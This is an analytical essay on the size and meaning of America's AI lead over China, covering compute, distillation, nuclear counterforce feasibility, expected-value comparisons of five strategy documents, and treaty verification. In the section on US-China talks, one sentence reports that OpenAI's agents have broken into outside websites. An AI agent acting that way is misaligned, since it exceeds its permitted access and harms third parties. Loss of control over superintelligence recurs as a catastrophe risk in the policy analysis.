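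Six to nine months seems a fair estimate of the American lead at the end of 2026. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the same range in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that export controls and a crackdown on distillation might widen the gap to as much as nine months.

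### From months to capability

Nobody seems to have settled how large the American lead should be. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how far ahead was far enough, and none had a clear answer.

Months are part of the problem, because their value depends on the speed of progress. One way to convert them uses the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, the research group behind this measure, found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By mid-2026, scaling01 put the doubling time at about four months. If both countries are on the same trend, the leader's tasks are longer by this factor:

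2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

| Lead | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 months | 2.2 | 4 | 16 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 64 |
| 24 months | 11 | 64 | 4,096 |

If the length of tasks that AI models can do doubles every four months, a four-month lead is a factor of 2 and a 24-month lead is a factor of 64. Suppose the Chinese model can do tasks that take a person eight hours. An American model four months ahead can then do 16-hour tasks, and one 24 months ahead can do 512-hour tasks, about 13 weeks of full-time work.

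The ECI shows a smaller version of the same effect. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, while models without reasoning gained 6. A seven-month lead therefore amounts to about eight points at the faster pace and less than four at the slower one.

A factor of 64 in task length doesn't make a country 64 times as powerful. The tests use software tasks, and the model only has to succeed half the time, which isn't good enough for most military operations. The advantage also depends on the length of the task that needs doing. The attack on the simulated corporate network takes an expert 20 hours. If China's models can reliably do 40-hour tasks, both countries can break into networks like that one, and an American model that handles 2,560-hour tasks has no extra advantage there. But if China's models stop at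 16 hours and America's at 32, only America can break in, even though its lead is just a factor of two.

The United States also has an advantage in how many copies of a model it can run, which tests of a single model don't measure. If two countries have equally good models but one can run 16 times as many copies, that country is stronger. DeepSeek has admitted that it can't offer V4 Pro to most customers because it lacks chips, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

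### Why sixteen times the compute buys only half a year

The top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, whose estimate ChinaTalk reports, calculates that this should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. It thinks distillation cuts that lead by about half, to 6.5 months, which agrees well with the measured gap. The evidence on distillation is scarce, however, and comes partly from experiments that DeepSeek published in 2025.

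These figures allow a rough estimate of how much compute a longer lead would take. If 16 times the compute gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months. If distillation still cuts the lead by 6.5 months, the US needs about 50 times China's compute for a 12-month lead and about 670 times for a 24-month lead. Without any distillation, the US already has enough compute for a 12-month lead and would need about 170 times China's compute for 24 months. The high end of Anthropic's range therefore seems out of reach unless China's chip supply collapses or American research speeds up.

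China might get fewer chips in future. American officials say that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips and that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand. They haven't proved this publicly, but if they are right, enforcement could remove a large part of China's supply.

Distillation has also become harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defenses have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says testers trying to recover hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. But ChinaTalk describes several ways around the defenses, including resellers who provide access to Claude through foreign proxies. A coding model's actions also remain visible when its reasoning is hidden, and a Chinese lab can run the code to check whether they worked. In September, Anthropic disclosed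 that an Alibaba campaign aimed at software engineering and other long tasks had collected 151 million exchanges.

The effect is probably uneven, because China seems to copy most in coding, which is also the skill that matters most for hacking and for automating AI research. An average lag could therefore overstate the American lead in the fields most important to the five documents' arguments. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, shows that Chinese researchers have also considered military uses of distillation.

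Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three other ways Chinese labs can save compute: inventing better methods, copying other labs' methods, and using other labs' models. Only inventing better methods could take China past the United States, and labs with more chips have an advantage there. Theft, unlike these three, can remove the whole lead at once, though the Americans could still run more copies of the stolen model. A 24-month lead is no safer from theft than a six-month one, and the stolen model is worth more.

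Aschenbrenner worries about China's electricity, and other writers worry about its talent and data. Qian thinks none of these will change the lead much in the next few years. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but power plants don't make up for missing chips. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese labs mostly train on the same internet text as American ones. Her argument about talent is weaker over a longer period, because 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that more and more of the top researchers who study in China stay there to work.

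### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

If American AI systems made research three times as fast, a seven-month lead would equal 21 months of ordinary progress. The lead would still equal 21 months after China reached the same speed, because China would remain seven calendar months behind.

The public measurements don't clearly confirm Amodei's claim that such a speedup began in the summer of 2026. Epoch AI describes the ECI's rise since September 2024 as linear. If research productivity had tripled and nothing else had changed, the trend should show a visible bend.

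There are some signs of acceleration. The doubling time for software tasks has shortened, and by scaling01's estimate, Anthropic's models were gaining about 25 ECI points a year by July 2026, while OpenAI's were gaining about 14. But Anthropic's figure drops to 18 without Mythos Preview, whose score is an estimate. Both the ECI and the task lengths began rising faster around the time of the first reasoning models, which humans invented. Companies also spent far more on chips in those years.

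A straight line on the index doesn't rule out self-acceleration either, because if each new point is harder to gain than the last, research may have to speed up just to keep the pace constant. Benchmarks also lag behind the labs, since a company may use a model for research months before anyone outside can test it. As of late 2026, it is reasonable to conclude that AI helps with AI research, but that nobody outside the companies has shown that it has made overall progress much faster.

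If such a speedup happens, China may get some of it soon. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 is about as good as the best American models at writing the low-level code that makes chips run experiments efficiently. Chinese labs would still have far fewer chips to run the experiments on, so the American compute advantage would matter more in an intelligence explosion than the current lead in models.

### What a disarming strike would need

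Even a large lead in AI would not give the United States a strategic monopoly unless it allowed the country to neutralize China's nuclear weapons. Subnuclear dominance is easier because it doesn't require this. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 warheads in 2024 and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. If 300 of those warheads could reach the United States, an American attack and missile defenses together would have to stop each one with a probability of about 99.8% for an even chance that none arrived. This assumes that failures are independent, which they wouldn't be in practice, because a single submarine that the Americans missed could launch a dozen missiles.

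In the Foreign Affairs essay *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that AI is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence soon, partly because a government would need to be nearly certain of success before attacking. Each part of China's arsenal poses a different problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to use sensors, drones and interceptors.

China has six submarines that carry long-range ballistic missiles. Better AI software could pick out fainter sounds from the noise of the sea, but sensors would still have to be near the submarines because light and radio waves don't travel far through seawater. If an underwater drone can hear a submarine five kilometers away, covering the South China Sea would take about 45,000 drones. They would need power and a way to report from underwater, and China would try to find and remove them. China's submarines are noisier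 than American ones, so the US Navy may already be able to follow some of them, but it would have to find all of them at the same moment. If four were at sea and the Navy had a 90% chance of finding each one, its chance of finding all four would be only 66%.

China also carries long-range missiles on trucks, which can hide in tunnels. AI can search satellite pictures for them far faster than people can, and this may be where software alone helps most. But after a truck is found, it can move before a missile arrives. If an American missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and the truck drives at 40 kilometers an hour, the truck could be anywhere in an area of more than 1,200 square kilometers. The attacker needs to watch it continuously or have weapons nearby, and both require hardware.

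The Gulf War, Aschenbrenner's own example, suggests that even a large technological lead may not be enough to destroy mobile missiles. Coalition aircraft flew roughly 1,500 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scuds and related targets, but the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) could not confirm that they had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Sensors are much better today, but the coalition had the 20-to-30-year lead that Aschenbrenner wants AI to reproduce.

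**Missile defense.** Missiles in silos are easy to find, but China could launch them before American warheads landed. The United States would then have to shoot them down, and it had only 44 ground-based interceptors for long-range missiles in 2025. Interceptors in orbit could attack a missile during the few minutes when its engines are burning, but most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth at any given time. In *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a panel of the American Physical Society found that stopping a rapid salvo would take more than a thousand orbiting interceptors per missile. For 100 missiles, that means more than 100,000 interceptors, several times the number of working satellites in orbit in 2025.

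Aschenbrenner imagines thousands of interceptors for every missile, so his numbers are about right. The hard part is producing and launching them. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2025 that a space-based system able to stop one or two North Korean missiles would cost $161 billion to $542 billion over 20 years. AI could design cheaper interceptors and better guidance, and robot factories could lower the cost further. China could respond by building more missiles, and its factories would be improving too.

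Hacking the network that carries launch orders would avoid most of this construction, so it is the quickest way for an AI lead to matter. It is also the hardest to trust, because militaries isolate these networks and keep backups, and the attacker can't rehearse on the real system without giving the attack away. The 2026 cyber tests provide little evidence about whether it would work. Even the best American models failed at least three in ten attempts at the simulated corporate attack, and that network had no defenders. Future models will be much better, but a president would still have to risk American cities on software that has never run on its target.

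China could also make such an attack less useful by letting officers launch nuclear weapons without orders if they lose contact with Beijing. That would make accidental nuclear war more likely.

### Design time and building time

AI can speed up the design of all these weapons, but building, testing and deploying them still takes time, even if robots do much of the work.

The required lead depends on China's response as well. Say that the United States needs 30 months to go from superintelligence to a working system for finding submarines and launchers. China gets equally good AI some months later and then needs 12 months to field decoys, quieter submarines or jammers. With a seven-month lag, China is ready after 19 months, 11 months before the Americans are. The United States gets a chance to strike only if its lead is longer than the difference between the two building times:

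required lead = 30 − 12 = 18 months

If robot factories cut the American building time to 15 months and China's stays at 12 months, a lead of just over three months is enough. If the American system takes five years to build, the lead would have to be just over four years. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how people can agree about the measured gap and still disagree about whether it is decisive.

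China also doesn't have to wait for better AI. As soon as it expects an American bid, it can start building decoys and tunnels, keep more submarines at sea and prepare to launch on warning. This supports Fearon's view that countermeasures could work even against superintelligence. He can't rule out an invention that nobody has thought of, and an AI far smarter than people would be the most likely source of one. But the United States would also have to build it and be almost certain that it would work the first time.

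## The same calculation applied to all five documents

The required lead and the meaning of winning differ across the five documents. Every percentage in the table is a reader's inference, with the supporting wording or reasoning in parentheses.

| Document | What counts as winning | Lead required | Condition for success | Status quo odds | Policy odds | View of the alternative | Prescription |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
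| Situational Awareness | Military dominance, then a settlement with China | About 2 years, or "mere months" if the intelligence explosion is fast | Labs protect their secrets and weights | 10–20% ("we will completely surrender this advantage") | 40–65% (a couple of years would mean "complete dominance") | A treaty is "fanciful", and defeat could end freedom for a century | Lock down the labs, then start a government project |
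| Amodei's entente essays | A lasting advantage for democracies | Not stated ("even just a temporary one") | China lacks millions of chips, and rivals accept the offer | 2–9% (only well-enforced controls stop China) | 8–32% ("at least the possibility") | AI-powered autocracy is "too terrible to contemplate" | Chip controls, military superiority and shared benefits |
| The Commission's 2024 report | Acquiring AGI first | Not stated | Contracts, funding and priority for supplies | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | A "Manhattan Project-like program" |
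| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Nobody gets a strategic monopoly | None | Rivals can see and sabotage a bid | 2–13% (loss of control "highly likely", and rivals would interfere) | About the same for now | A bid for monopoly ends in sabotage or disaster | Deterrence and ordinary competition |
| Anthropic's *2028* | Bargaining power and control over AI's rules | 12–24 months, and growing | Tighter chip controls and less distillation | 1–4% (the bad scenario "happens" without new measures) | 4–20% ("may be possible to lock in") | A "destabilizing neck-and-neck race" | Chip controls, action on distillation, AI exports |

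The odds are for a decisive American lead, except in the entente row, where they are for a lasting advantage that may fall short of dominance. Anthropic's policy has a 40–70% chance of meeting Anthropic's own standard, a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is about as good as Aschenbrenner's odds. Its odds fall to 4–20% for a decisive lead only because a lead of 12 to 24 months may not be decisive.

The Commission's row is nearly empty because its evidence supports only a ceiling, the inferred 75–90% chance that the United States reaches AGI first.

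### Changing one assumption at a time

Suppose that the government follows Aschenbrenner's advice and that each of the four factors in the chain is 85%, the middle of the range his wording suggests. The odds of a decisive lead are then 52%. Replacing one assumption at a time shows which disagreements matter most:

| Assumption changed | New value | Odds of a decisive lead |
|---|---|---|
| America is certain to be first, the most the Commission's program could achieve | 100% | 61% |
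| Rivals sabotage half of all bids, as Hendrycks and colleagues might expect | 50% | 31% |
| The chance of being first by a decisive margin is the one inferred from Anthropic | 18% | 13% |
| Labs are as easy to rob as Aschenbrenner thought they were in 2024 | 12.5% | 8% |
| Control is as hard as Hendrycks and colleagues expect at full speed | 12.5% | 8% |
| Control is nearly hopeless, as Tegmark fears | 5% | 3% |

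(The status quo odds for Situational Awareness are higher than 8% because they include narrow victories after China has caught up.)

Control affects the odds most and being first affects them least, although most of the public argument is about who is ahead. Sabotage alone leaves the odds at 31%, which might still tempt a government that thinks the alternative is bad. To show that a bid for dominance is a bad gamble, Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also need their pessimism about control or a high risk of war.

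Aschenbrenner could fairly dispute the 13%. It is based on about a 30% chance that a lead of 12 to 24 months would be decisive, whereas he expects dominance from the upper end of that range. Raising that chance to 80% raises the odds to about 32%. Most of the difference between him and Anthropic is therefore about how likely a lead is to be decisive, and the rest is about how likely the United States is to get one.

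### Two advisers who both expect America to be first

Two invented advisers agree that an American project has a 90% chance of being first and an 80% chance of then having a long enough lead. They disagree about what happens next:

| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Lead used before theft or sabotage cancels it | 80% | 50% |
| Control of the AI kept | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of a decisive lead | 52% | 11% |
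| Chance that the Americans lose control | 6% | 25% |
| Value of racing | 46 | −14 |

Victory is worth 100 here, loss of control −100, and everything else 0. If the best alternative to racing is worth 30, Adviser A recommends racing and Adviser B recommends against it. They would give the same advice only if the alternative were worth more than 46 or less than −14. It could be worth less than −14 if, for example, China would probably build the same AI and lose control of it.

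The two advisers would still disagree if both became 99% sure that America would be first. Racing would then be worth 51 to Adviser A and −16 to Adviser B. Adviser B would be more opposed than before, because a project more likely to succeed in building superintelligence is also more likely to lose control of it.

### Which advice survives low odds

Under the break-even rule, the required chance of winning depends on the value of the alternative and the risk of catastrophe. With victory at 100, defeat at 0 and catastrophe at −100, racing needs at least these odds:

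| Value of the alternative | 5% risk of catastrophe | 20% risk | 40% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| 10 | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| 30 | 35% | 50% | Impossible |
| 50 | 55% | 70% | Impossible |

"Impossible" means that the required chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe add up to more than 100%.

The policy odds of 40–65% in Situational Awareness justify a race if the alternative is worth 10 and the risk of catastrophe is 20%. If the alternative is worth 30, only the upper part of that range is high enough. Aschenbrenner doesn't treat the risk as small either. He sees "a real chance" that the final stage of the contest will take place during a world war.

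A crash program to be first adds much to the odds of a decisive lead only if the odds at every later step are high. Raising America's chance of being first from 80% to 95% adds less than three percentage points in the original example, but almost 11 if the later factors are all 0.9. The Commission's program is therefore worth most to somebody who already expects the later steps to go well, and the Commission gives Congress no reason to expect that.

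Chip controls can make sense at much lower odds because they have smaller downsides than a national project. The midpoints of Anthropic's ranges rise from 2.5% to 12% with its policies, so the policies are worthwhile if they do less than about 9.5 units of harm. An extra five-point risk of catastrophe, perhaps because the controls make China desperate, would equal a little over half of that limit. A ten-point risk would make the policies a mistake, unless a large but indecisive lead is valuable too, as Anthropic believes. Protecting the labs against theft is even easier to justify, since it also keeps dangerous models away from terrorists.

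The entente is in between. Odds of 8–32% could justify an all-out race only if the alternative were very poor, but the entente can still make sense at low odds if it relies on bargaining and a failed offer does little harm.

Deterrence is the only one of the five proposals that depends on the odds being low. An American government that values the standoff at 30 and puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% should abandon the standoff if its chance of victory is above 50%. That threshold is within Aschenbrenner's range, so a president who believed him would have reason to break the standoff even if sabotage were a serious threat.

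### Evidence that China and the United States can agree

The value of the alternative depends partly on whether China would agree to limits. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner writes that "the odds we get something good-enough here seem slim". He argues that governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also realize that it could decide who dominates the world, so they will not dare to stop. He considers climate treaties a far easier problem. He also cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a case in which disarmament during rapid technological change was destabilizing.

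Events since September 2026 count against the strongest version of this argument. That month, American and Chinese officials discussed AI for the first time within their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). The official texts in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the American text uses the term "super intelligence" for the technology. Both governments promised another exchange in or by November.

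An incident channel could prevent a war that neither side wants. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Christopher LaRoche, who points out that if runaway AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that it wasn't a deliberate attack. This scenario is plausible, since OpenAI's agents have already broken into outside websites.

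Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that people always control it, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China, announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

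On the same day Trump also said "Whoever wins SI wins", where SI is his abbreviation for super intelligence (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). He apparently believes both that AI will decide who dominates and that the two rivals should limit it together. Aschenbrenner's argument implies that the first belief should override the second. That may still happen, but the first belief hasn't kept either leader from negotiating.

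Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump is willing to talk because he is confident that America is ahead. This gives some support to Anthropic's claim that talks go best from a position of strength, though it explains only why the American side is willing to talk. The talks also began while the measured lead was well under the 12 months Anthropic wants.

### The skeptics' case

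The leaders announced no limit on AI research, model training or computing power, and the promises they did make are modest and vague. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an "incident", and who would answer the hotline on each side. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention the channel or the new dialogue. Trump and Xi's conversation may have been the exchange due in November. If so, the only published text on AI from it is Xi's general remarks.

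The military pledge is weaker than Bessent made it sound. It appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, what counts as a "major" operation, or how much human involvement is enough. An officer who approves a machine's target list in three seconds might satisfy the pledge. The pledge also wouldn't stop either country from building superintelligence.

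Meanwhile, the competition intensified. A rule further restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day the leaders met (*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026)). Bessent said the pledge had nothing to do with the contest for supremacy and that American labs had to keep their lead. Beijing had threatened countermeasures against the new controls that week, and the trade truce needs an extension by January 10.

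Experts in both countries and Taiwan doubt that summits will change much. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but expects no substantive change in relations (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, thinks Beijing's goal was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Chan considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

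The Cold War gives some hope that rivals can reach agreements, but the process was slow. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first treaty limiting strategic weapons in 1972. At that pace, a hotline in 2026 would be followed by an AI treaty in 2035, several years after the decisive period predicted in most of the five documents.

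### How much a treaty would change the advice

On the ICD 203 scale, "very unlikely" means 5–20%, and Chan's second "very" suggests the bottom of that range. Suppose the chance of an enforceable treaty before anyone builds superintelligence is 5–10%, a treaty is worth 60, and holding back without one means losing the race, which is worth 0. Holding back is then worth 3 to 6. With a 20% risk of catastrophe, racing needs a 23–26% chance of success to match that. If the chance of a treaty were 50%, racing would need a 50% chance of success.

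On these numbers, the 2026 summits are a poor reason to reject Aschenbrenner's advice. But a deterrence standoff is another alternative to racing, and it could be worth 30 without a treaty. That would also raise the required odds to 50%. His case therefore depends at least as much on sabotage failing to deter anyone as on diplomacy failing.

The summits also haven't tested what China would do if the United States offered to slow down. So far, American officials have offered talks while tightening the chip controls. If China refused to accept limits or promised to keep talking under those conditions, that would be weak evidence about how it would respond to a more generous offer.

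### Catching a cheater in time

For a treaty to work, each side has to discover cheating before the cheater gains a decisive lead. If inspectors need four months to notice a secret project and the other country then needs two months to restart its own, the cheater gains six months. That achieves little if a decisive lead takes two years, but it is enough to win if one takes three months.

Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties assumes that a lead of months would be decisive, though he calls this only plausible. Someone who thinks dominance requires a two-year lead has much less reason to fear a treaty-breaker. A fast intelligence explosion therefore affects both sides of the break-even rule, making a short lead more valuable and the alternative to racing less stable.

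Hendrycks and Khoja describe research on verification as "early yet promising". One method they mention checks where chips are. A trusted server can send a message that only one particular chip can sign, and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away. This helps detect smuggling but doesn't reveal what the chip is computing.

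To find that out, inspectors need records of the work. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to keep them. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would have to show that each snapshot came from a permitted training run. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of all of them. If a country declared a million chips and secretly used 2,000 of them for forbidden training, a sample of 1,500 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 2,000.

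Undeclared chips are a harder problem. The servers in the Supermicro smuggling case were worth $2.5 billion. If a server with eight chips costs $350,000, that comes to about 57,000 chips, more than DeepSeek reportedly had in early 2025. Inspectors would also need access to chips made in China. Bessent says Chinese companies are ordering few Nvidia H200 chips because they are trying to build their own, so a system that relied on American chips would cover less of China's computing power each year. Chip controls can allow more time for an agreement, but they also encourage China to make the chips that would be hardest for Americans to inspect.

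Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect states to hurry to build any of this unless the threat of sabotage pushes them to. Verification would then depend on rivals threatening each other convincingly without starting a war.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

Even in 2030, it may be hard to tell which of the five documents was right. Anthropic's good scenario is a forecast of what happens if the government follows the company's advice, and governments rarely follow advice completely. The November chip rule covers overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power, one of the gaps Anthropic wanted to close, but China can still buy H200s under license. If the American lead in 2028 is ten months, Anthropic can blame the remaining gaps, and if it is 15 months, a critic can say that the lead would have grown anyway.

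Suppose a paper gives a 10% chance of a decisive lead under the status quo and a 60% chance under its proposed policy. If the government ignores the advice and no decisive lead appears, the 10% looks accurate, but the 60% remains untested. Comparing years with and without the policy isn't a reliable test either, because governments tend to tighten controls when they fear the lead is shrinking, so the policy can seem to cause the decline that prompted it.

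Deterrence is even harder to score. If nobody bids for dominance by 2035, Hendrycks and colleagues might be right that the threat of sabotage prevented it. Alternatively, nobody may have been able to build superintelligence by then, or no government may have wanted to.

A single outcome is also weak evidence about whether a probability was right. Suppose one forecaster gives a decisive American lead a 10% chance and another gives it 50%. If it doesn't happen, the evidence favors the first forecaster by only 0.9 to 0.5, or less than two to one. If it does, the evidence favors the second by five to one. Forecasts of intermediate steps would be more useful, such as the lead in months that CAISI measures at the end of 2028, or whether the two countries have agreed on inspections. An author could give two forecasts for each step, one with the policy and one without, and say in advance what would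 count as adopting it.

### Forecasts that change the odds

A public forecast of American dominance can also give China a reason to prevent it. Suppose that an American project has a 50% chance of success if nobody interferes, and that China's chance of stopping it equals the chance of American success that China believes in, since a more frightened government tries harder. If China believes a forecast of 50%, it stops half of the otherwise successful projects, and the true odds fall to 25%. The only forecast that remains correct after China has read it satisfies

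p = 0.5 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 1/3.

A correct public forecast may not exist if China's response is all or nothing. Suppose China launches missiles if it thinks the American chance of success is above 35%, and the missiles reduce that chance from 50% to 20%. If China believes the forecast, any number above 35% provokes the attack and lowers the chance to 20%, while any lower number prevents the attack and leaves the chance at 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues would have this problem with any number they published, because deterrence works by making rivals react to the odds.

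In January 2025 Amodei called a durable American lead only a possibility, but Hendrycks and Khoja omit that hedge and quote only "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". They use the line as evidence that the leading companies are planning for fully automated AI research and that other states can't safely assume the companies will fail. If American researchers read a hedged sentence as a plan, Chinese intelligence analysts may too. Hendrycks and Khoja also warn that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work.

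New models can have the same effect as forecasts. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who reacted to Mythos Preview by writing that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Anthropic presents this as a reason to act quickly, and a Chinese official could draw the same conclusion.

Expecting an American victory can also make it more likely, because more allies may join the US coalition and contribute their chips, engineers and markets. Anthropic expects a commanding lead to attract partners, and Aschenbrenner expects China to accept a settlement once it knows it can't win. Both outcomes depend on other countries believing the United States will win. But allies and rivals read the same essays, so an author can't easily persuade Japan of this without also persuading China.
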